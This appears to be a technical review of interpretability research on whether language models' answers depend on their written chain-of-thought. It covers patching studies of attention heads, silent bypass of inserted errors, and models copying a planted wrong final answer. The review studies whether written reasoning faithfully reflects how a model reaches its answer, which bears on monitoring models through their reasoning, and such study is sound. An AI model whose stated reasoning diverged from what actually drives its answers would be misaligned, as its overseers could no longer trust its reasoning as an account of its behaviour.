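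Jia and Mu's bypass figures also depend on how they label the continuations. They used another language model as a judge to separate silent bypass from self-correction, in which the model notices the error and fixes it. Across their three datasets, the share of correct continuations labeled silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% under four versions of the judge's instructions. The labels seem sound on GSM8K, where human annotators agreed with 98.6% of those they checked. On harder tasks, the share of continuations that end in a wrong answer is more reliable.

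Gemma's loss of −52.5 on the logic puzzles means that the reasoning text has a large effect on the margin, in an unexpected direction. Ye and colleagues treat the negative loss as evidence that the answers do not depend on the reasoning, because Gemma solved 99% of the puzzles and became more confident when they corrupted a step. But if the answers did not depend on the text, corrupting it should leave the margin unchanged, and the loss would be near zero. The corruption may increase the margin by adding a negation. It can turn "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the "No" might favour "False" whether or not the model follows the logic. That would increase the margin whenever "False" is the correct answer.

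### Which part of the reasoning matters

Ye and colleagues also looked for the step, excluding the first, whose corruption causes the largest average loss. They call its position the reasoning horizon and say that it lies 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps contribute little or even do harm.

The paper's results do not support such a narrow range. The horizon falls between 63% and 100% of the way through the reasoning, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task are within the stated range. For Llama and DeepSeek on the logic puzzles, the horizon is the last of 16 steps, so there is no later reasoning that could lose influence.

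The design makes the horizon hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small loss at one step could mean the model doesn't rely on that step, or that the earlier steps were already enough. Deleting the later steps also puts the corrupted step directly before the answer, where it may have more influence than in the full text.

Jia and Mu found the opposite pattern. Errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning led to wrong answers in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for errors three quarters of the way through. Some of this difference arises because an early error leaves the model more steps in which to build on it. Errors led to wrong answers in 19.7% of cases when one or two steps remained, and in 41.0% when nine or more remained.

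Mehrafarin and colleagues also moved single vectors from the reasoning into a direct-answer run, and found that earlier vectors had stronger effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning led to a correct answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for those from the last quarter. The figures for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, at 36.0% and 23.2%.

The early vectors needed long outputs to work well. When Llama could write them, a single choice of position and layer in the first quarter solved 71% to 80% of the problems, while no single choice in a later quarter solved more than 24%. When Llama could write fewer than 25 tokens, the last quarter did best, but only after the researchers had tried at least 50 choices.

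Llama was right 62.5% of the time when the swap led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a short final answer. The latter is barely more than the 8.7% it got right with no swap.

The experiment shows only that such a vector is enough to restart successful reasoning. A vector from the first sentence may do this even if the model took its answer from the last line in the original run.

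### Difficulty and training

The studies agree most that reliance on the text increases with difficulty. Jia and Mu found that this also holds within a single dataset. Across 29 MMLU subjects, all with four-option questions, the rate ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in "global facts". Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also report a higher index on GSM8K problems that require more computation, but they tested only 20 problems and the pattern has exceptions. For example, the problem whose answer had the second-lowest probability without reasoning scored zero.

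Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. These figures overstate how well they can separate the two, because their hardest category, multi-step arithmetic, contained only numerical errors. Any extra effect of those errors therefore appears in the model as an effect of difficulty. On the same arithmetic task, numerical errors led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time and misleading sentences 18.6%. Incorrect labels also explain some of the difference between datasets. In a small random sample, human annotators found errors leading to wrong answers in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, while the automatic labels gave 44%. The datasets kept the same order under the human labels, with 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K.

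The evidence on the effect of reasoning training is less consistent. Phi-4-mini-reasoning had a higher mediation index than phi-4, which suggests it relied more on the text. Jia and Mu found that a small Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed errors less often than Llama-3.1-8B (2.7% vs. 62.8% on MMLU, and 16.8% vs. 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard). A model that checks its work could show both patterns, because it would read its reasoning closely and reject a wrong step. The comparison is also imperfect because Jia and Mu kept only longer responses from the distilled model.

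### Why these measures do not identify heads

All these interventions change too much at once to isolate the effect of a single head. Editing the text can change the output of every head that attends to it. Researchers who replace a residual stream vector are replacing the combined output of many components. In Llama 3.1 8B, the vector after layer 17 includes contributions from 544 heads and 17 MLPs at that position.

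A layer-by-layer profile can still narrow the search for heads that read the reasoning tokens. If patching the reasoning positions after layer 9 changes the answer but patching them after layer 10 does not, then heads in layer 10 were the last to read something useful from those positions. Shortcut heads may read from the question instead. Finding them would require patching the question positions layer by layer with vectors from another question of the same length, while holding the vectors at the reasoning positions fixed.

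Testing units smaller than whole vectors does not automatically separate the routes either. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) tested internal features linked to both the reasoning and the answer, and found that they affected the answer similarly whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. A component can therefore matter to an answer in both conditions without carrying that answer by a route that bypasses the written reasoning.

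*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests individual heads in models that process images as well as text. Its puzzles can be solved by matching objects or by matching the relation between them. The researchers patched each head in Gemma-4-26B and found a few that pushed the model strongly toward the relational answer. When they zeroed the three strongest, accuracy fell to chance when the model answered directly, but was still 100% when it wrote out its reasoning.

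The model therefore needs those heads to answer directly but not when it reasons in writing. They may still push towards the same answer after the reasoning, in which case they would be good candidates for shortcut heads. Prompts that pair a puzzle with reasoning for a different answer could show whether they do.

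## Heads that take the answer from the question and heads that take it from the reasoning

A word that a model needs for its next step can appear both in the question and in the reasoning it has already written, and different heads may take it from different places. Dutta and colleagues made what they believe was the first map of these sources, using Llama-2 7B and puzzles about invented creatures. Later studies have looked for heads that bypass the written reasoning and heads that rely heavily on it.

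### Several sources for the same word

One of the puzzles asks whether Max is bright, given that he is a lempus, that all lempuses are tumpuses and that all tumpuses are bright. The model reasons in five short sentences. It starts by writing that Max is a lempus and that lempuses are tumpuses, from which it concludes that Max is a tumpus. It then adds that tumpuses are bright and concludes that Max is too. In each sentence it predicts a subject and then a completion. Dutta and colleagues treat these ten predictions as subtasks of three kinds. The model decides which subject to write next, copies a statement from the question, or combines two statements into a new one, which they call induction.

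To simplify the map, they first removed the heads that seemed to matter least, replacing each head's output with its average over puzzles containing false statements about real things. They removed a different number of heads for each subtask, aiming to keep about 90% of the full model's correct predictions.

| Subtask | Next word | Kind | Where heads found the word | Heads kept (of 1,024) | Accuracy kept |
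|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Max | Decision | Question | 549 | 100% |
| 1 | lempus | Copying | Question | 470 | 93% |
| 2 | Lempuses | Decision | Question | 407 | 96% |
| 3 | tumpuses | Copying | Question | 407 | 100% |
| 4 | Max | Decision | Question and reasoning | 470 | 99% |
| 5 | tumpus | Induction | Question and reasoning | 549 | 93% |
| 6 | Tumpuses | Decision | Question | 549 | 94% |
| 7 | bright | Copying | Question | 407 | 88% |
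| 8 | Max | Decision | Question and reasoning | 407 | 95% |
| 9 | bright | Induction | Question and reasoning | 361 | 91% |

They summarise the result as keeping more than 90% of the original accuracy with about 400 heads, which holds for four of the ten subtasks. Four hundred heads is far too many to count as an isolated pathway, and the full model got every step and the final answer right in only 35.9% of the puzzles.

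The researchers then traced each predicted word backwards through the heads that remained:

1. Find the heads whose output at the last position favours the correct next word.
2. For each of these heads, find the position to which it gives the most attention.
3. Compare the vector at that position with the model's stored token vectors, to see which word it represents.
4. Find the heads in earlier layers that wrote this word there, and repeat from step 2 until the trail reaches the first layer or the first token.

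In one puzzle, the model had to write "impus" after "Stella is". Eight heads collected the word from the question, and seven heads wrote it. A few sentences later, the model had to write "jompus" after "Stella is impus. Impus is jompus. Stella is". Four heads collected the word from the question, four collected it from the model's reasoning, and three wrote its first token.

Some heads took the right word from a third source, the worked examples at the start of the prompt. The examples use the same invented names in other roles, so a name taken from them is correct only by coincidence. Most of these heads were in the first half of the model, and fewer were active in the later subtasks.

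Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model has parallel pathways to its answers, some from the reasoning and some directly from the question. Their map shows that a word can have several sources, but it doesn't show that any route ignores the reasoning. In subtask 7, the model has just written "Tumpuses are" and needs "bright", which so far appears only in the question. A head has to fetch the word from there, but it can find the right statement only because the model has just written "Tumpuses" in its reasoning. If the model had written the name of another creature, the same head would presumably have fetched another word. This head is not a shortcut head, because what it fetches from the question depends on the reasoning.

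The ten subtasks also end before the final "True" or "False", so the map describes how Llama-2 writes its reasoning, and only indirectly how it would take an answer from finished reasoning.

The tracing method follows only the position with the most attention, which may not be where a head gets what it writes. Dutta and colleagues did not intervene on the paths they traced. They also traced them in a model with about half its heads removed, where self-repair may have caused the remaining heads to do things they do not normally do. A direct test would change the creatures named in the written reasoning and check which heads still write the same word.

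### A claim of shortcut heads in GPT-2 Small

The most explicit claim to have found shortcut heads comes from a five-week project for an AI safety course. Ashioya (2026) patched individual components of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, and sorted them into two groups. The first group, which Ashioya says "genuinely use CoT reasoning", includes the head L0H1 (head 1 in layer 0, counting from zero), with a score of +0.54, and the MLP in the same layer, with +4.3. The second group, which Ashioya says bypasses the reasoning entirely, contains the MLP in layer 10, with −0.64, and 36 heads, including L7H6, with −0.33. By this classification, a quarter of the model's heads are shortcut heads.

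A later forum post that builds on this project explains that a negative score means the model's output got worse when a head received information from the run with reasoning.

A shortcut head, as defined earlier, should not get a negative score on such a test. Its contribution is the same whatever the reasoning text contains, so swapping in its output from a run with different reasoning should change nothing, and its score should be close to zero. A score of −0.33 suggests that the output of L7H6 did depend on the reasoning. There are several ways in which that could happen:

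- The head reads from the question, but the reasoning draws some of its attention away. Suppose it gives the question a weight of 0.6 without reasoning and 0.3 with it, and its push towards the right answer falls from 1.0 to 0.5. Swapping in the weaker output then lowers the score by 0.5.
- The head reads the reasoning and copies the wrong number, such as the intermediate result 1164 instead of 1228.
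- The head pushes against the correct answer when that answer appears in the text. Heads in the last layer of the small number-sequence model described earlier seemed to push away from the correct result.
- The swapped output comes from a prompt so different that later components respond badly to it.

Only the head with diluted attention resembles a shortcut head, and a head that copies the wrong number is the opposite of one. The crossed prompts described earlier could distinguish the two kinds of head.

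The positive scores are no easier to interpret. L0H1 is in the first layer, so it reads the token vectors before any other component has processed them. It can pass on which words are present, but nothing the model has worked out from them. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that the first MLP mostly refines the representation of individual tokens. If so, swapping its output is close to swapping the words themselves. A high score would show that the words affect the output, but not that the model reasons with them.

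It is also doubtful that GPT-2 Small uses written reasoning to do arithmetic at all. According to the forum post, the model gave the correct answer to two-digit additions a probability of about 0.01% in Ashioya's tests. An intervention that made the correct answer 70% more likely would raise this only to 0.017%. At that level, patching scores reflect small changes in the probability of answers the model would almost never give. The model may still be able to copy a number already in the text, and copying alone could give some heads a positive score.

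Another experiment in the forum post used a task that suits GPT-2 Small better, telling requests ("Can you pass the salt?") from questions about ability ("Can you lift this rock?"). Each sentence came with a short explanation that classified it correctly or incorrectly. The experiment patched all 144 heads one at a time between the two versions. Between 13% and 15% of the heads scored above 0.001 and none scored below −0.001, so the experiment found no shortcut circuits. The suggested reason for the difference from arithmetic is that GPT-2 can distinguish requests from questions to some extent, but may have to fall back on crude heuristics in arithmetic.

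That explanation is plausible and fits the evidence that models depend on the text differently when a task is hard for them, but the experiment is too small to support it. It covered two sentences, with explanations that the author wrote, and the largest effects were around 0.02. The task also had no clear answer that the model could reach by another route. For the sentence about the salt, the wrong explanation changed the most likely next token from a line break to "I".

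A real shortcut head would also score close to zero here, as about 85% of the heads did, so this result cannot rule out shortcut heads. Ashioya's negative scores are also not enough to show that such heads exist.

### Several steps of logic without written reasoning

The word "shortcut" suggests a guess, a memorised answer or a crude rule of thumb. A direct route can do more than that. Hong and colleagues found heads that carry out several dependent steps of logic before the model has written anything. A simple version of their problem is:

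- Rules: A or B implies C. D implies E.
- Facts: A and D are true, and B is false.
- Question: what is the truth value of C?

The model has to reply with a minimal proof, which here begins "A is true". To write the first letter, it must find the rule that ends in C and the facts about A and B, then select the one that is true. If the question is about E instead, the proof has to begin with D.

Hong and colleagues studied this first letter in Mistral-7B, using pairs of prompts that differed only in the letter asked about. They swapped the activations of individual heads between the two prompts and found that 14 heads mattered most. These heads fall into four families, and one head belongs to two of them. The MLPs had little effect, apart from the first one.

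To test whether the 14 heads were sufficient, the researchers swapped all of them at once and held the other heads at their original values. A score of −1 means the model still prefers the original answer as strongly as before, and +1 means it prefers the other question's answer just as strongly. Swapping all 14 heads gave a score of 0.98. The last column shows the score when they left one family out of the swap.

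| Family | Heads | Layers | What the heads do | Score without the family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 5 | 9–14 | Find the rule that ends in the letter asked about | −1.02 |
| Rule-moving | 3 | 13–15 | Carry information about that rule to the last position | −0.99 |
| Fact-processing | 3 | 14–16 | Read the facts | −0.25 |
| Decision | 4 | 17–19 | Read the letter that starts the proof | −0.89 |

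Leaving out any one of three families makes the effect almost trivial. Hong and colleagues say this of every family, but without the fact-processing heads the score still moved from −1 to −0.25, which is over a third of the full shift.

Further swaps support the roles the researchers assign to the heads. When they swapped the positions of the two rules, patching the keys of the rule-locating heads raised the model's error much more than patching other heads did. When they swapped which of A and B was true, the only activations at the facts with a strong effect were the keys of the fact-processing heads. Of the attention the best-studied decision head gave to the problem itself, more than 60% went to the correct letter in the rule and in the facts.

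In Gemma-2-9B, the researchers found 13 heads in layers 19 to 30 that also fall into four families. They caution that similar attention patterns do not prove that heads have the same function.

The models got only somewhat over 70% of the problems right, even though the problems were easy in several respects. Each had one "or" rule and one simple rule, exactly one of the two premises was true, and the answer was always "true". The families also work largely one after another, so a longer chain of rules would need more layers, and the number of layers limits how many successive steps a model can compute in a single pass.

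The prompt contained no finished reasoning for the heads to bypass, so the experiment shows what a direct route can compute, but not whether a model still uses that route after writing out its reasoning. A follow-up experiment could test this by adding a proof for the question about E to a prompt that asks about C, and checking whether the decision heads still push towards A at the end.

The result also matters for how people read written reasoning, because the text leaves out some of the model's steps and presents others in a different order than the model performed them. By the time the model writes the A in "A is true", the first step of the written proof, it has already found the rule and compared the facts.

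In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on similar problems and found that the same heads could read from different places depending on the question. When the question was about a simple chain of rules, the heads in the last layer gave over 90% of their attention to the letter asked about, where earlier layers had already stored the answer. When the chain included an "and" or an "or", they gave that letter less than 5% of their attention and read the rules and facts instead.

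A single direction in the second layer's output controlled this switch. Subtracting it on questions about the simple chain made the model begin its answer as if asked about the other chain. Adding it on questions about the other chain moved more than 95% of the attention back to the letter. The model still failed to give the simple chain's answer in over 90% of these cases, presumably because earlier layers had not stored that answer at the letter. So a head that reads only from the question on one set of prompts may read from elsewhere on another.

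### Heads that follow the reasoning while the model answers

The heads at the other extreme attend most to the reasoning while the model answers. *From Reasoning to Answer* calls them Reasoning-Focus Heads. The researchers looked for them in three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using 100 problems from the mathematics set MATH-500 for each model. In each model, most of the top ten heads were in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B.

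Ranking heads by total attention favours the longer part of a text. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 question tokens and 1,000 reasoning tokens, about 91% goes to the reasoning, only because the reasoning is longer. This explains the high scores of the early-layer heads above. The researchers judged the middle-layer heads to be less affected, because their attention moves through the reasoning in order, starting at the beginning when the model starts its answer and advancing as the answer continues. The movement often stops near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model has reached a solution and begins to check it.

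The top ten Reasoning-Focus Heads in each model overlapped very little with two familiar types of head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, while retrieval heads copy relevant details from a long text. *From Reasoning to Answer* suggests that Reasoning-Focus Heads may therefore do something new.

Reasoning-Focus Heads might help diagnose a model's errors, as one failed problem shows. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify an expression into the form Ar² + Br + C and wrongly wrote "C is 0", without explaining why. Averaged over all heads, attention at that point went mostly to nearby words. One Reasoning-Focus Head gave about five times as much attention as the average to an earlier remark that the r³ term was zero and could be ignored. The model seems to have confused the r³ term with the constant. This diagnosis is reasonable, but the researchers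 did not switch off the head to see whether the error disappeared.

A head that tracks the reasoning in this way may not be responsible for the final number. These models usually write a tidy solution before the final result, and the ranking averages attention over that whole answer, so the head may mainly help rewrite the earlier steps.

The study also used activation patching, but on the residual stream, so it did not test individual heads. It paired questions such as "Considering sides of pentagon, which is correct: 5 or 6?" with a version about a hexagon, and the reasoning ended with the same wording in both. The researchers then replaced the vector at the number in the reasoning with the corresponding vector from the other run. This closed up to about half of the gap in the logit difference between the runs. If the logit for 6 was four points higher than the logit for 5 in one run and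 four points lower in the other, closing half of the gap would leave the two answers tied. The rest of the gap could have come from the question, other parts of the reasoning or the start of the answer.

Replacing the number's vector stopped having an effect in roughly the same layers where replacing the vector just before the answer began to have one. This suggests that heads in those layers moved the information from the first position to the second. The Reasoning-Focus Heads are in roughly the same layers, and *From Reasoning to Answer* treats this overlap as support for their role. But the effect was stronger when the number followed the same "boxed" tag in both the reasoning and the answer, and an induction head could use that repetition to copy the number. Since Reasoning-Focus Heads are mostly not induction heads, other heads in the same layers may explain the patching result.

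### Heads that return to a few sentences

*Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a related type, called receiver heads. Most heads spread their attention over much of the reasoning, but receiver heads keep returning to a few earlier sentences. To find them, the researchers calculated how much attention each sentence gets from later parts of the text through a given head. They then measured how unevenly the head distributes this attention, using a statistic called kurtosis:

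kurtosis = average of (v − mean)⁴ / (average of (v − mean)²)²

Here v is the attention a sentence receives, and the averages are over all sentences. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme values. The kurtosis is about 98 if one sentence in 100 gets all the attention, and 1 if half of the sentences share all of it equally.

The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis generally attended most to the same sentences, more so than randomly selected heads, whose scores had an average correlation of 0.45. Receiver heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also seemed to concentrate more on single sentences than those in the corresponding model without reasoning training. Ablating receiver heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads.

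*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses these heads to score sentences by how much attention each sentence receives from text several sentences later. Many of the high-scoring sentences contain a plan or a check but add no calculation or fact. A head that attends to "let me try substitution" may help determine what the model writes next, but it cannot copy a numerical answer from those words.

Receiver heads are weak evidence about how a model takes its answer from finished reasoning, because the method selects them by how they connect one part of the reasoning to another, not by what they do at the answer position. If ablating them throughout a run lowers accuracy, that may be because the model wrote worse reasoning, as in the ablations by Dura and colleagues.

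### Attention to real and shuffled reasoning

Attention to the reasoning might reflect its position or length more than its content. To separate these, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, measured attention from the final answer token to the reasoning with the sentences in their original order and in a random one. They conclude that the model attends to the meaning of the reasoning if the two measurements differ by at least seven percentage points, and otherwise call the attention positional. The table gives the gaps for three open models, with 50 examples per task.

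| Task | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Basu and Chakraborty report that the distilled reasoning model has the largest gaps, and take this as a sign that reasoning training makes a model process its steps more deeply. Their figures give this little support. The distilled model's gap is larger than Qwen3-8B's only on film reviews, and the two models' averages over the five tasks are almost identical, at 9.8 and 10.0 points. Both models differ more clearly from the smallest one than from each other. Basu and Chakraborty also say they placed the cut-off at a natural break in the results, but the gaps run from 5 to 6, 7 and 8 with no such break.

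Shuffling is a limited control because it changes the order of the sentences but keeps every word and number. A head that attends to a result wherever it occurs could give the reasoning the same attention both times, and the test would classify it as positional even though it reads content. For example, the smallest model had a gap of zero on GSM8K, yet removing a single sentence from its reasoning changed the answer 55% of the time. A better control for finding heads that read content would use the reasoning for a different question.

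In a separate test on 15 GSM8K problems, Basu and Chakraborty found that 71% of R1-Qwen-1.5B's attention at the final answer token went to the question and 29% to the reasoning. *From Reasoning to Answer* studied the same model on other mathematics problems and found much more attention on the reasoning than on the question.

Part of the explanation may be how the two studies divide up the text. *From Reasoning to Answer* counts the special token at the start of the text separately and reports that it drew a noticeable share of attention. The figures of 71% and 29% add up to 100%, so the question's share may include attention to that token. That would make the model look more dependent on the question than it is. One study also measured only the final token of the answer, while the other averaged over all answer tokens.

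Basu and Chakraborty add that the 29% is largely positional, but their shuffling test did not include this model. They also found that the model's most likely next token stopped changing at layer 7 of 28, and infer that it settles on an answer before information from the reasoning arrives. The patching experiments in *From Reasoning to Answer* are evidence against this, since vectors from the reasoning could still change the answer in the middle layers. The two studies used different tasks, so how early the model settles on an answer might depend on the task.

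## Heads that copy the last number and skip the steps

A head that reads the written reasoning may read only its final result. In the working for 264 + 964, heads at the answer position could copy 1228 from the last line and take nothing from the 1164 before it. The answer would then depend on the written result but not on the steps leading to it. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) argues that small models mostly copy the answer this way when the arithmetic is already finished. The evidence comes mainly from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B.

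### Giving the model a finished solution

A model that uses chain-of-thought generates its reasoning, then reads an answer from it. Experiments with edited text often mix these two stages, as Jia and Mu's did by letting the model continue reasoning after the edit. Liu isolated the reading stage with prefix completion, in which the model receives a question and a finished solution, presented as the start of its own reply. The solution ends with "####", the marker that precedes the answer in GSM8K, and the model has to answer immediately. The paper describes these same solutions as human-written in one appendix and as the model's own in another.

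Liu used the first 500 test problems in GSM8K. When the models wrote their own reasoning, Qwen solved 67.0%, Llama 45.6% and Gemma 66.2%. For the main tests, Liu kept only the problems that each model had solved. The table gives accuracy with three versions of the reasoning. The changed numbers differ from the originals by about 30%.

| Reasoning in the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
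| All numbers changed, including the answer | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Steps changed, correct answer kept | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| Nothing changed | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |

Keeping the correct answer in the text raised accuracy by 54 to 92 percentage points, even though every other number was wrong. Correcting the steps as well added at most 2.4 points. The Gemma figures are less reliable. Gemma failed on 40% of problems with an intact solution, but another table in the paper gives its accuracy in that condition as 99.7%.

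Qwen and Llama already scored at or near 100% with wrong steps, so correct steps could barely raise their scores. Liu therefore repeated the test on the base version of Qwen, which had not been instruction-tuned. It scored 73.5% with wrong steps and 75.5% with correct ones. This is a better test, but some of the remaining errors may have come from the base model's trouble with the answer format, which correct steps would not fix.

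### A wrong answer is worse than no answer

Models could have ignored the steps because they could not use the steps, or because the stated answer made them unnecessary. To find out which, Liu kept the steps correct and either replaced the answer with a wrong number or cut the text off before the answer first appeared, which left about 80% of the text.

| Reasoning in the prompt | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
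|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Correct steps, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Correct steps, cut before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| The same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46.1% | 19.7% | 21.3% |

Qwen could finish the calculation in about 40% of cases when the text stopped before the answer, but in only 7.6% when the text gave a wrong answer. Qwen copied the wrong answer in 92.4% of cases, Llama in 91.1% and Gemma in 57.4%. Liu concludes that copying takes precedence over a calculation the model could otherwise complete, but leaves open whether copying suppresses the calculation or just outweighs it.

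Liu replaced every occurrence of the correct answer, not just the last one. If the working contains "1164 + 64 = 1228" and then repeats 1228, both copies change, and only the sum itself still contradicts the wrong number. Kang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B never followed a change to the last copy alone but almost always followed a change to the last two.

The shortened text still contained numbers and typically ended on an intermediate result such as 1164. The last number left was the correct answer in only 5 of Qwen's 308 problems, so its successes must come mostly from further calculation, though usually only a little. In 237 of the problems, one operation on two numbers in the last remaining sentence was enough to reach the answer. Qwen solved 45.1% of those and 22.5% of the others.

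These percentages probably understate how much information the steps contain. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compares forced answers with free continuations from the same unfinished reasoning, and reports that forcing an immediate answer fails on nearly half of the problems whose answer is already recoverable. Qwen may have had enough information to solve more than 39.9% of the problems if it could have written another line.

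### When the correct answer is still in the text

Liu's distractor test is stronger evidence of copying, because it leaves the whole solution intact and adds a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 45" after it. Before running the test, Liu decided that a model that copied the wrong number more than 70% of the time was not mainly searching the text for the correct answer. Qwen copied wrong numbers that were one higher or lower than the correct answer 94.9% of the time, and random wrong numbers 88.1% of the time. Llama's rates were 94.7% and 87.2%.

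Gemma copied the wrong number only 19.4% and 11.7% of the time on a subset of 196 problems where it responded normally to an unaltered solution. It copied the wrong number far more often in the replacement test, which removed the correct answer. The subsets differ, but the comparison suggests that Gemma can choose between two stated answers and will copy a wrong one if it is the only one available.

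The wording around the number affected copying as much as its position did. The table shows how often Qwen and Llama copied the same wrong number when it appeared in different sentences.

| Text added after the solution | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| "Therefore, the answer is" and the number | 89.3% | 87.7% |
| "But wait, actually it should be" and the number | 77.0% | 84.6% |
| The number alone | 44.8% | 26.0% |
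| "Note:" and the number | 20.6% | 33.9% |

The models therefore tend to copy the last number that the text presents as an answer, not simply the last number. They still did this when three invented markers replaced the hash signs, so the behaviour does not depend on a familiar format. When the added number was an intermediate result from the solution, Qwen copied it 86% of the time, but Llama did so only 25% of the time.

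The position of the answer step still has a large effect on accuracy. Liu moved the step containing the answer to different places and shuffled the others. Qwen's accuracy was 61% with the answer step at the start, 69% with it three quarters of the way through and 99% with it at the end. This may explain why models often tolerate shuffled reasoning. Keeping the answer step last while shuffling the rest recovered 99% of the accuracy Qwen lost in a full shuffle and 93% of what Llama lost.

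Liu also looked at ordinary runs, in which the models wrote their own reasoning without interference. The final answer matched the last number in the reasoning 96% to 97% of the time, and even wrong answers matched it in 90.5% to 95.7% of cases. Liu argues that a model that computed its answer would not repeat the last number so consistently when it was wrong, but a model that uses every step would produce the same match as one that copies if it made a mistake in its second step, reasoned correctly from there and reported the result.

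### Which heads do the copying

To find heads that might copy the answer, Liu ranked them by how much attention the last position before the model's reply gave to the correct answer in the text. The ranking and the ablations used different problems.

Llama gave the clearest result. Setting the outputs of its top five heads (out of 512) to zero reduced accuracy from 99% to 79%, while zeroing sets of five random heads made no difference on average. The five heads are in layers 10 to 15, the last six of the model's 16 layers. None of them mattered alone, which would make sense if several heads copy the same number.

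Of the 21 errors that this caused, 14 were two or three times the correct answer. Liu takes these errors as a sign that the model had switched from copying to recalculating. It isn't clear why recalculating would double or triple an answer, and the pattern could also come from damage to how the model writes numbers. Mean ablation of top-ranked heads lowered Llama's score by at most 6.5 points, so part of the 20-point loss may come from removing something these heads output for every problem.

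In Gemma, the head with the largest effect, L14H4, was not among the top five heads ranked by attention. Zeroing those five lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points, while zeroing L14H4 lowered it by 19.4. When Liu replaced L14H4's output with its average, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. L14H4 may therefore write nearly the same thing for every problem, like the head in Nanda's example that always adds 100. Such a head would carry no information about whether the answer is 72 or 45. Replacing the outputs of 20 Gemma heads with their averages did lower accuracy by 52 points, so some of those heads probably carry information about the particular problem.

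Qwen relies on more heads. Zeroing its top five did not reduce accuracy. Accuracy was still 93.5% after ten heads and 85.5% after 14, then fell to 67.5% with the 15th and 22.0% with the 20th. When averages replaced the zeros, removing 20 heads lowered accuracy by 33.5 points. The random controls used only five heads, so they don't show how much removing 20 of the model's 336 heads at random would lower accuracy.

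Liu also patched Qwen's heads, copying their outputs from runs with the steps in order into runs with the steps shuffled. Patching the best 20 heads together raised accuracy from 69.3% to 88.0%, or 61% of the way to a perfect score. Only six were also among the top 20 heads by attention to the answer. The best single head was in the first layer, so its input was limited to individual tokens. Some of these heads may help the model keep track of the order of the text instead of copying the answer.

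Induction heads copy tokens from earlier in the text, so they might also be the heads that copy the last number. Seven of Gemma's top 20 induction heads were also among its top 20 copying candidates, as were five of Llama's and two of Qwen's. The overlaps in Gemma and Llama are larger than chance would produce, but the overlap in Qwen is not.

A head that copies the final number perfectly would still count as a reasoning-reading head, not a shortcut head, though it reads very little of the reasoning. To identify such a head, researchers would have to change the final number and the earlier steps separately. Liu's ablations do not make this comparison for individual heads, so the evidence that the models copy the number is better than the evidence for what any one head does.

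### Larger models and other tasks

The two larger models Liu tested copied more selectively. Qwen2.5-7B copied an added wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B did so between 4.5% and 31.7% of the time, depending on the kind of number. Both still relied heavily on the presence of the correct answer, which added 94.0 and 79.8 points, respectively. But correct steps added 19.6 points in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.4 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

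*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) reports much more copying at this size. Qwen2.5-7B followed a wrong final statement 59% of the time in one version of the test and 100% in another with a more strongly worded ending. The second figure includes answers with the right digits and an unwanted minus sign; without them it is 30%. Garcia replaced the correct final statement with a wrong one instead of adding the wrong one after it, so the wrong answer competed with one fewer copy of the correct answer. The gap between 9.5% and 59% shows how much these rates depend on prompt details.

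Garcia also varied the steps and the final statement independently, which is a fairer test of how much the steps matter. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly on 300 GSM8K problems.

| | Correct final statement | Wrong final statement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% | 40% |
| Wrong steps | 95% | 2% |

The final statement had the larger effect, but the steps also mattered. When the statement was wrong, correct steps raised accuracy by 38 points. When the statement was correct, accuracy was already near its maximum, so the steps could add almost nothing, as in Liu's first test.

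The rate of following a wrong statement fell to 30% in Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and 1% in Qwen2.5-32B. Size is not the only factor, because the newer Qwen3-14B still followed it 48% of the time. Reasoning training does not reliably remove the tendency either. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the wrong statement in 98% of Garcia's cases. In Liu's tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model of the same kind copied added wrong numbers 70.6% of the time, less often than the ordinary Qwen model of that size.

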